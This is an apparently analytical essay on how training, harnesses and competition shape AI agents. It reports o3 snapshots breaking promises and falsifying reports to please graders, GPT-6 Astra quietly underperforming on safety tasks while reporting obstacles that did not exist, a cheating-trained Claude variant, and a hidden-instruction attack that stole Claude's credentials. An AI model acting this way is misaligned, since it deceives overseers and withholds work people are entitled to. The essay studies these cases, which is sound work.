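They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The documents described preferences about matters with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late snapshots. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. The comparison between the two kinds of conflict is the most informative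 part of the design, because a model that had merely become more suggestible should have shifted in both.

In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Over training, its honesty had come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The pattern recurred in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

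Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted one coding habit by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift increased less, from 2 points to 15.

These results come from coding tasks and from training snapshots rather than the o3 that the public used. Even there, the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the increase by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much lighter than o3's, so both findings can be right. But reinforcement learning can't automatically produce reward-seeking.

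The paper also collects evidence from the internal representations of other models. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding representation in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell. This makes it harder to dismiss the models' written reasoning about graders as a figure of speech picked up from human text.

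None of this shows why the models want approval, if "want" is the right word. A model might treat approval as an end in itself, or might seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. The test gives the same result in both cases, but only the second kind of model would already be acting as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

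Developers usually respond to a wrongly learned goal by making training more varied, but this could make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, predicts that more varied training, for a fixed amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The paper also introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

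A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training where a strategy helps makes it 0.1% more common relative to strategies that don't help. A trick that works in only one environment starts out a thousand times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader checks. If all 10,000 rounds use that environment, both strategies grow equally and the trick keeps its lead. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 environments, the trick helps in only 100 rounds and grows by about 10%. The general strategy helps in all 10,000 and grows some 22,000-fold, which leaves it about 20 times as common as the trick.

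*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using an earlier toy model. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

However, trying to do what the user intends is also a general strategy, and it helps in nearly as many environments as reward-seeking. Varied tasks favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but they favor it over sincere helpfulness only if graders reward the wrong thing or reward-seeking was more common at the start. A developer with varied tasks and accurate graders might therefore get a generally helpful model, but careless graders would make reward-seeking a much greater worry.

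### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

Training can also leave a model with a disposition that lowers its score. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's flagship model, was doing oddly poor work on AI safety research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes OpenAI's November report at length, describes the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by models, stalled for days until the researchers switched to another model.

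OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the tasks in each pair differed only in names, comments and documentation, which presented one as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was presented as safety research and 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

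To find the reason, OpenAI measured the gap again after removing certain attempts from the comparison. The gap was 5 points without open refusals, and 4.7 points when the company also removed attempts in which Astra's written reasoning included a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every attempt with even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, since many of these tasks involve unpleasant-sounding work such as training a model to evade monitors. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

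The gap was near zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points during training. In some tests, one of the graders rated quiet withholding above both an open refusal and a complete job. According to the Price equation, training with this sort of error would turn withholding into a habit. But OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the gap, and it also suspected a set of examples used in a different stage of training. Subtracting that set's effect from the finished network closed the gap, but other experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain it.

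This is strong but limited evidence for the model-centred view. The company, tools and technical work were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model responded to the label. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The model's dishonesty is more troubling than its reluctance to help with work that looks harmful. That reluctance is hardly an attempt to gain power, and may be a value that the developer encouraged and training carried too far.

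### Drexler's selection argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, thinks people expect AI to have drives because every earlier intelligence evolved. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which brings together his articles from the site AI Prospects, he points out that organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers instead select models for performing tasks, and the training objective doesn't include the model's own survival. A model can therefore reason very well about self-preservation, and pursue a goal during a task, without having any long-term goal of its own. Drexler admits that the title of an earlier article in the series, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, leaves out important qualifiers.

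Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence often holds for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he argues that high capability doesn't require such systems. Building on his earlier proposals for AI services, he would organise large projects as human institutions do. Several models would propose competing plans, people would choose among them with advice from other models, and specialised systems would carry out pieces of the work with fixed budgets and deadlines. Such an assignment gives a system a reason to use fewer resources, not more. Critics and monitors with opposing roles would make it hard for the components to collude.

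The contrast with evolution is less decisive than it looks. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, and the wish to survive spread because it helped organisms do that. A drive that appears nowhere in a training objective can likewise spread by helping a model meet that objective. As Drexler says, a drive to survive helps little in present training, because a model gains nothing on one task by arranging to exist for the next. But attention to the grader helps a great deal, and the o3 results suggest that it did spread.

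So selection for high scores can give a model a drive, though one unlike an animal's. An experiment described in *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests this drive may be narrow. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus cheated freely on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

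A drive that depends so heavily on context lacks the persistence that instrumental convergence requires. If only the present score matters, a model has no reason to hoard computers for next year. During the task itself, though, it may cheat where the grader is weak or behave unpredictably where nobody is checking, and in the extreme it might try to take over the grading. These risks probably grow as developers train on longer tasks, because a plan that takes weeks leaves more room for gathering resources and avoiding interruption.

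Drexler's bounded assignments would help against hoarding and resistance to shutdown. They offer less protection against cheating, since both the split hotel bill and the broken promise occurred in small tasks with a clear end. He lists reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is under evaluation, among the real risks, but he regards them as problems of engineering and governance that don't follow from capability itself. The negative result on Olmo fits that position. But a drive that doesn't follow from capability can still appear unless developers work to prevent it, as with o3, whose developers did not set out to make a model that would break promises to score well with a grader.

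### Who chooses the training tasks

Developers choose what to train a model on. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, a guide for companies that build agents, advises them to begin by asking "What behavior do I want to increase, and how will I measure it?" Customer support, security triage and data analysis are among the jobs it says organisations need specialised agents for. For one of its own models, Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used 21 automatic checkers and generated about 1.2 million attempts. Nobody could mark that many by hand, so developers have a reason to prefer tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that has to pass tests.

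Højmark's team looked for reward-seeking in coding because AI companies train heavily on it and its tests give clear clues about what earns a high score. The companies do so partly because customers pay for coding. The disposition the team found is in the model, so a deployer that buys the model gets it whatever the contract says. But the disposition may have begun with a decision about which product to sell and how much to spend on checking the work. If the developer of the expense agent rewards accepted claims to avoid paying accountants to check them for honesty, the agent's habit of splitting bills comes partly from that spending decision.

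## How software and permissions turn a model into an agent

A model's trained habit of splitting bills has no effect until the harness, the software around the model, acts on what the model writes. If the model writes an instruction to submit a hotel claim, nothing is submitted unless the harness reads the instruction and carries it out. The people who build and configure the harness decide how long the model keeps working, what it can access and when it must wait for a person.

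In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) names four things a harness must have: a loop, tools, a way to manage the model's input, and at least one control that works even if the model disobeys. A prompt instruction to be careful would not count as such a control. Long-term memory and additional agents are optional.

### What each part adds

The loop carries out the step the model has chosen, gives it the result and prompts it for the next step. Without a loop, the model answers once and stops. It could still write a sensible plan for the hotel bill, but a person would have to perform each step and type in what happened. Whoever builds the harness also decides when the loop ends. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several harnesses, including OpenHands, which stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. On one payments task, the model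 Kimi K3 completed its design but then sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

An agent needs memory because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and, by itself, keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness must resupply the history at each step, and its designer decides what to drop or summarise when the history grows too long. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores every event in a separate log, so the agent can look up earlier steps and resume after a crash. Without memory, an expense agent could handle one receipt but would lose track of a long audit, and it would have no record the next day of a bill the software had rejected.

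A model alone can only advise, but tools let an agent change things outside the conversation. The developer may supply some of these tools, but the deployer usually decides which to connect. That choice also limits what supervision can achieve. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. For example, if a bank won't reverse a payment, an employee's approval doesn't make it reversible.

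Most useful tools also need credentials, the passwords and access tokens that other systems require before they accept a request. The deployer issues these, or an employee lets the agent use their own. A model without them can still read public web pages and work on files in its own workspace. Anthropic originally kept credentials in the same workspace where Claude ran the code it had written. An attacker who hid an instruction in a document only had to get Claude to read the credentials in its workspace, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic moved the tokens to a vault outside the workspace. A separate program now fetches the token and makes the request, so Claude can use a service without having access to the token.

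Approval rules determine which steps wait for a person. Claude Code used to ask before every file change and command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The change gave the same models more autonomy without retraining. It may have removed less human judgement than it seems, since users had been approving 97% of the requests and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Anthropic sets the default, a firm's administrator can choose another or disable auto mode, and individual users can switch modes as they work. Unlike the other parts of the system, approval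 rules aren't necessary for a model to act, and without them it can do the same things with nobody checking first.

Finally, a harness can let one agent start others. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, for a program for making video games, then made the same request of a harness in which one agent planned, another built and a third tested the result. The lone agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game that worked, at more than twenty times the cost. This comparison is one engineer's judgement of one pair of programs. A single model can do all three jobs, but agents tend to praise their own work, and the engineer found it easier to make a separate tester sceptical. In Anthropic's hosted service, agents can also pass tools to one another, so a deployer that connects a tool has to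 consider every agent that might use it.

### One model in several harnesses

Li and colleagues measured how much the harness matters by running five models in each of four harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4, a collection of hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in a sparser harness called PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. A firm comparing the two models would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which was better depending on which of these harnesses it used.

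The models themselves started nearly all attempts to repair errors. Li and colleagues think the harness mattered mainly because it determined whether a model found out something had gone wrong. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and in 34 runs the agent waited on a command that never finished and received no signal. GPT-6 Astra avoided much of this by setting its own time limits.

However, no harness made a weak model perform well. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between two and six of the 63 tasks, depending on the harness. The scores show that testing a model always means testing it in some harness. But they come from one run of each task and measure success, not harm, so they don't show that changing the harness would alter how often an agent splits bills.

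### Five levels of autonomy

A harness can make an agent competent without giving it much autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
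|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests steps | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Shares the tasks, edits the plan, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
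| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues claim that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They imagine a user asking for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and keep the model, tools and computer the same at each level. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get access or skip it. At level 5, the agent changes its plan whenever it meets an obstacle and delivers a finished report without consulting anyone.

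The level affects how much the model's dispositions matter. If a hotel bill were rejected, a level 2 expense agent would report the problem and the employee would decide what to do. A level 5 agent would have to resolve the rejection itself, so whether the firm ended up with false records would depend on what training has taught the model to do.

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, doing sums that nobody checks. They would say it has a high level of autonomy but little agency, because it can do so few things.

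Products on the market show a similar separation. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Some products offered ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. On platforms where firms build their own agents, people typically made the design decisions at levels 1 and 2, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour. The products also differ in their tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval rules.

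*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its harness code alone, without running the agent. This is safe and takes few resources, but Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. Two firms could install the same approval step, and one might read every request while the other approved them all without reading them.

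### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, drew on millions of interactions from two sources. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It also sampled about a million actions from thousands of customers whose own software calls Claude, but it could see those actions only in isolation.

A run lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Only the longest one in a thousand runs nearly doubled in length. The median stayed near 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small number of ambitious uses.

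Experienced users turned off manual approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted more, on about 9% of runs compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so some of the supervision in these sessions depended on the model's training as well as on the user's settings.

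A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to find out who made the decisions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions after an instruction from an expert in the task, compared with five after one from a novice. A user may therefore still control the purpose of a long chain of unsupervised actions.

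The February study also finds that users grant less autonomy than models could handle, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest runs in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But Anthropic admits that the two figures measure different things, since a fast agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Most firms would also have good reason to keep checking the work of a model that fails half the time. The overhang may well be real, but this comparison can't show how large it is.

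The study is limited by its focus on one company's product and on programming, where tests expose many mistakes. Users also chose their own settings. Claude presumably worked well for the people who reached 750 sessions, so some of the difference between them and beginners may reflect who stayed. Claude classified much of the data, and Anthropic benefits if customers believe they can safely delegate more.

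Outside data complicate the finding that runs lengthened smoothly across model releases. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the software analytics firm Jellyfish Research, tracked Claude Code in the spring of 2026. The longest one in a thousand runs lasted 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6 and rose above 150 after users began trying Opus 4.7. Jellyfish Research attributes the rise to the new model, but the figure later settled near 90 minutes, within the older model's range, so the rise looks more like a burst of experimentation than a lasting effect. These times also include waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

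### How far capability limits the choice

One objection to Feng and colleagues is that a model that gets lost after ten steps cannot usefully be given level 5. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, build this limit into a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate what an agent can do on one five-level scale and what it may do on another, and the capability rating caps the permission. For example, an agent that can complete tasks but cannot plan open-ended work may act only under supervision. Within the cap, the firm sets the permission based on the risk, whether the actions can be reversed and who will answer for mistakes. Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first. They also describe a data engineering agent that the company deliberately kept below its cap. Under this scheme, the deployer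 can grant less permission than the agent's capability allows, but not more.

The autonomy test that Feng and colleagues propose also depends partly on capability. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks with no help from a user. If the agent reaches a required success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. Suppose the required rate is 90%. An expense agent that manages 80% alone but 92% when someone answers its requests for approval is at level 4. If a new model raises its unaided rate to 93%, it moves to level 5, although nobody has changed its approval rules. The test does reflect design to some extent, since an agent that the harness blocks until someone approves would fail the unaided round however capable it was. But it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how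 much its designers require it to accept.

Better models also increase the demand for autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier scheme by Morris and others in which higher levels of autonomy become available as capabilities progress. Anthropic's use of Claude Code fits this. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have learned to give better instructions, but the higher success rate probably also affected how often they stepped in.

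Developers also change the harness as models improve. Anthropic's engineer writes that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context window filled, so an earlier harness regularly cleared its history. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit, and the engineer stopped clearing the history. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the building agent then worked coherently for more than two hours.

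An outdated assumption of that kind only wastes money, but the same mistake about a restriction can be dangerous. A firm that gives an agent a limited access token assumes that the agent can't do much harm with it, and a more capable model may find a way. Anthropic cited Claude's growing intelligence as a reason for putting credentials out of its reach instead of just narrowing what they allow. A firm that upgrades the model without changing any permissions can therefore end up with an agent that can do more than the firm meant to authorise. Feng and colleagues allow for this in their proposal for certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change of model, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to reapply.

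## Why competition favours autonomous systems

The expense firm switched off its confirmation prompts because employees found them tiresome. Even if nobody had complained, it might have switched them off once a competitor began handling claims without paying anyone to check them. According to an old argument in AI safety, this competitive pressure will turn most useful AI into agents, whatever individual developers and deployers prefer. If that is right, replacing one careless firm will not help for long, because its replacement will face the same pressure.

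The argument began as a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested in 2011 that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen quotes Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the answer to a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. The expense agent would be a tool if it only drafted claims for the employee to submit. Since the calculation is the same, a firm can turn a tool into an agent by letting it act on its answer.

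### Services instead of agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops a fuller alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. His main example is translation. A translation system would do better if it knew a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, and it might come to outperform every human translator, but it would still only turn one text into another and stop. The collection would eventually cover every task, including the development of new services, so society would have general intelligence without a single general agent.

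Earlier writers imagined that rapid progress would come from an agent that rewrites itself to become more intelligent. Drexler answers that AI research is a set of tasks, such as designing and testing networks, and that developers can automate these one at a time. Progress would speed up without any system modifying itself. Drexler accepts that this research would produce agents, such as self-driving cars, but he objects to giving one system a broad goal such as curing cancer. Medical research already consists of many separate jobs, and the law requires people to oversee several of them, so he counts human oversight as part of the task.

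His later essay on "open agencies" applies this to large projects by having models propose rival plans, people choose among them and specialised systems do the work. No planning model needs a goal that it would defend against change, because people state their goals in prompts and a new prompt produces new plans. One very capable model could fill several of these roles. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be more efficient for driving or playing a board game. For a job like building a factory, he thinks merging planning, management, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would be costly and simplify nothing.

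Drexler also considered whether competition would force people to give up control, and found the arguments for this surprisingly weak. Speed matters in tactics, but strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for people to deliberate. A system that could make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, illustrates this with a military commander. The system presents plans that trade off damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and the commander picks one. He argues that commanders would not want a machine to guess what they want, because they don't want to give up their power.

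This seems right about generals and chief executives, but it is less reassuring about everyone below them. A chief executive who insists on choosing the company's strategy may be happy to stop paying people to approve expense claims, and most decisions that agents now make are of the second kind.

### Why systems that act are worth more

Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic: keeping a person in the loop takes time, and that time matters more as the machine gets faster. If an AI needs 60 seconds to prepare an expense claim and an employee needs another 60 to check it, dropping the check makes the process twice as fast. If a better model prepares the claim in 6 seconds, dropping the check cuts the total from 66 seconds to 6, making the process eleven times as fast. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over fractions of a second, a human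 check on each trade would put a firm out of business.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players worked with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves but later mainly picked among moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Few firms can measure the value of supervision as clearly as chess players, who find out who won. A firm whose agent splits hotel bills sees only that more claims go through, so it may remove the human check long before the agent is reliable enough to work without it.

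Branwen's second reason is that systems learn better when they can act. A system learning to grip objects from a record of random robot-arm movements would probably find no successful grips to learn from. If it can move the arm, it can try its best guess, see how it fails and try again. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. A system that can choose which data to examine, or how long to think about a problem, learns more from the same effort. An agent can also choose not to act, so once it has enough experience to know when acting would not help, it should do at least as well as any tool.

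This second argument shows less about deployment than it seems to. AlphaGo had to play to learn, but once trained it could have advised a human player without making a move. Drexler considers reinforcement learning compatible with his proposed AI services for much the same reason, since developers can let a system act during training and then sell one that only answers questions. Language models also acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text rather than by acting. Still, a model that learned by acting may keep dispositions from that training when used as an adviser, as OpenAI's o3 did when it learned to side with its grader.

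Even the economic argument for autonomy doesn't require handing goals over to the system. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor reconsiders high-frequency trading, where people are most obviously too slow. A firm could do all the learning and make all the strategic choices beforehand, with people involved, and then deploy a program that only reacts to patterns in numbers. Nobody would approve individual trades, but the program would have no wider aims. The author expects this to produce the same benefits in most cases.

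The author is less confident about large organisations, and imagines founding a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, the owner can dictate every recipe and policy, but this takes up most of the owner's attention. With thousands, the owner has to let staff decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health. An investor who wants to own businesses in many industries stops managing and rewards whichever companies promise the most profit. At each step, the person in charge gives others broader goals because supervising them closely takes too much attention. The author expects people to be tempted to give AI broader goals for the same reason, but thinks that services will reach human level months to a decade before broad agents do.

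Bayesian Investor and Branwen both assume that human supervision reduces performance, while Drexler thinks good design can keep the loss small. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the 2019 report, Scott Alexander reasons that if services are less effective than agents, people will eventually face pressure to build agents. He adds that he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees. Drexler probably rejects the premise, since he expects a well-organised set of services to match a general agent. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much performance a firm loses by keeping people in charge, which probably varies a great deal from one job to another.

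A tool might also become an agent without competition. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner who asks an AI for the best plan that the owner's resources allow. Those resources include the AI, which may be more capable than the others. The best plan could therefore put the AI in charge of carrying it out, and an owner who followed that plan would turn the tool into an agent.

### An agent that makes money for its owner

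Drexler's comparison is about what advanced AI can do for society as a whole, but the people who buy AI have their own interests. If services could already design products, analyse markets and draft contracts as well as any agent, a general agent would add little to what the economy can produce. An investor might still prefer one. The investor could tell the agent to increase a bank balance by any legal means, with no end date, and would not have to choose among plans. The agent could also make the investor money without creating value for anyone else, for example by buying up scarce restaurant reservations and reselling them.

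Drexler concedes much of this. In the 2019 report he writes that people may well build agents that pursue open-ended goals, such as maximising money, and that these agents raise particularly difficult problems. He also thinks general agents will probably appear unless somebody actively prevents it. His argument is therefore better read as a claim that society would lose little by doing without such agents than as a prediction that nobody will build them. He comes close to the institution-centred view in the 2018 talk, where he said he worries less about whether organisations can align their AI than about whether the organisations themselves are aligned with general goals.

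Owners have some reason for caution too. The Bayesian Investor post expresses reluctance to let an AI choose a scheme for making money, because the AI might not distinguish a sound scheme from one that would collapse like Bernie Madoff's. But the post also says its author was probably willing to take that risk when less experienced. Markets contain many inexperienced investors, and only some of them need to take the risk to create demand.

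### Incentives inside the argument for catastrophe

One of the most careful arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on incentives as well as systems, although people often associate this fear with the model-centred view. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first premise, about systems, is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes and executes plans, and understands what power over people would allow it to do. Carlsmith gives this 65%. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, which he puts at 80%. The probability that both are true is therefore 52%.

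The remaining premises are that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, that some deployed systems will seek power, that they will permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

He uses "incentives" broadly. If people will pay for tables and the only affordable material is flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. Similarly, firms might build planning agents because planning is useful, because training such agents is the cheapest way to get some other ability, or because planning emerges by itself in a sophisticated system. He gives most weight to usefulness. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies pursue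 agents because users want them, and that models also become more driven as training makes them more effective.

Carlsmith's 20% doubt rests mainly on the possibility of something like Drexler's proposal. Under such a proposal, a chief executive's work might be split among three systems: one that generates plans, one that predicts earnings and one that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. No component would be trying to run the company. Carlsmith points out that the combination could still plan and act like an agent, and that the humans within it would face pressure to step aside because they are slower.

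Carlsmith's third premise also depends on incentives, since unsafe systems matter only if somebody finds them attractive enough to deploy. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore try to prevent catastrophe by changing what firms gain from deployment, even without knowing how to make the models safe.

### A game with two firms

A game shows how two firms can both end up with an arrangement that neither prefers. Each firm chooses either to have people supervise its AI or to let it run autonomously. The numbers are invented profits, with firm A's listed first.

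| | Firm B supervises | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A supervises | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one of two rival firms automates, it saves on staff, undercuts the other and takes customers. If both automate, neither has an advantage. Competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and both bear the cost of occasional accidents.

If firm B supervises, firm A gets 3 by supervising too and 4 by automating. If firm B automates, firm A gets 1 by supervising and 2 by automating. Firm A therefore does better by automating whatever firm B does, and firm B faces the same choice. Both automate and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had supervised. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the risks.

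A firm gets 1 more by automating than by supervising, whatever the other firm does. A charge on autonomy reverses the choice if it is greater than 1. The charge could be a tax, legal liability or the loss of customers who distrust unsupervised systems. With a charge of 1.5, a firm whose rival supervises gets 2.5 by automating and 3 by supervising. If its rival automates, it gets 0.5 by automating and 1 by supervising. Both firms therefore supervise and get 3 each, and neither pays the charge. A charge of 0.5 would not change either firm's behaviour and would leave each with 1.5.

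A promise by one firm alone is much less effective. If firm A commits to supervision, firm B still does best by automating. Firm A's profit falls from 2 to 1, and firm B's rises from 2 to 4.

Firms that compete year after year can also avoid this outcome, because each can threaten to automate for good if the other does. A firm that automates first gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half. Reasonably patient firms could therefore keep supervising without any outside charge, provided each can see what the other is doing. This becomes harder as more firms join. Carlsmith makes the related point that among many developers, some will probably be overconfident or unusually willing to take risks.

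The dilemma depends on the payoffs. If supervised systems sold better, a firm that automated alone would earn less than 3, and the dilemma might disappear. The game also includes payoffs only for the two firms. If autonomy harmed nobody else, customers might be glad that both firms had automated, because prices would be lower.

### Agents and pledges in 2026

The consumer market of 2026 largely bears out Branwen's economic prediction. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for its more expensive subscriptions in September and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for a competitor, Meta's Muse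 agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

These products are not much like Drexler's narrow services, because one agent handles many kinds of task and can act before anyone asks. Their popularity is weaker evidence that competition drives autonomy, because a company with no rivals would also sell agents if its customers wanted them. To show that competition matters, one would need an example of a company that took more risk than it would have chosen without rivals.

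Anthropic's decision on pausing comes closer to that. In 2023 the company promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to do so. It argued in the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The commitments covered when to build new models, not how closely people supervise them, but Anthropic reasoned like a firm that expects to fall from 2 to 1 while its rival rises to 4.

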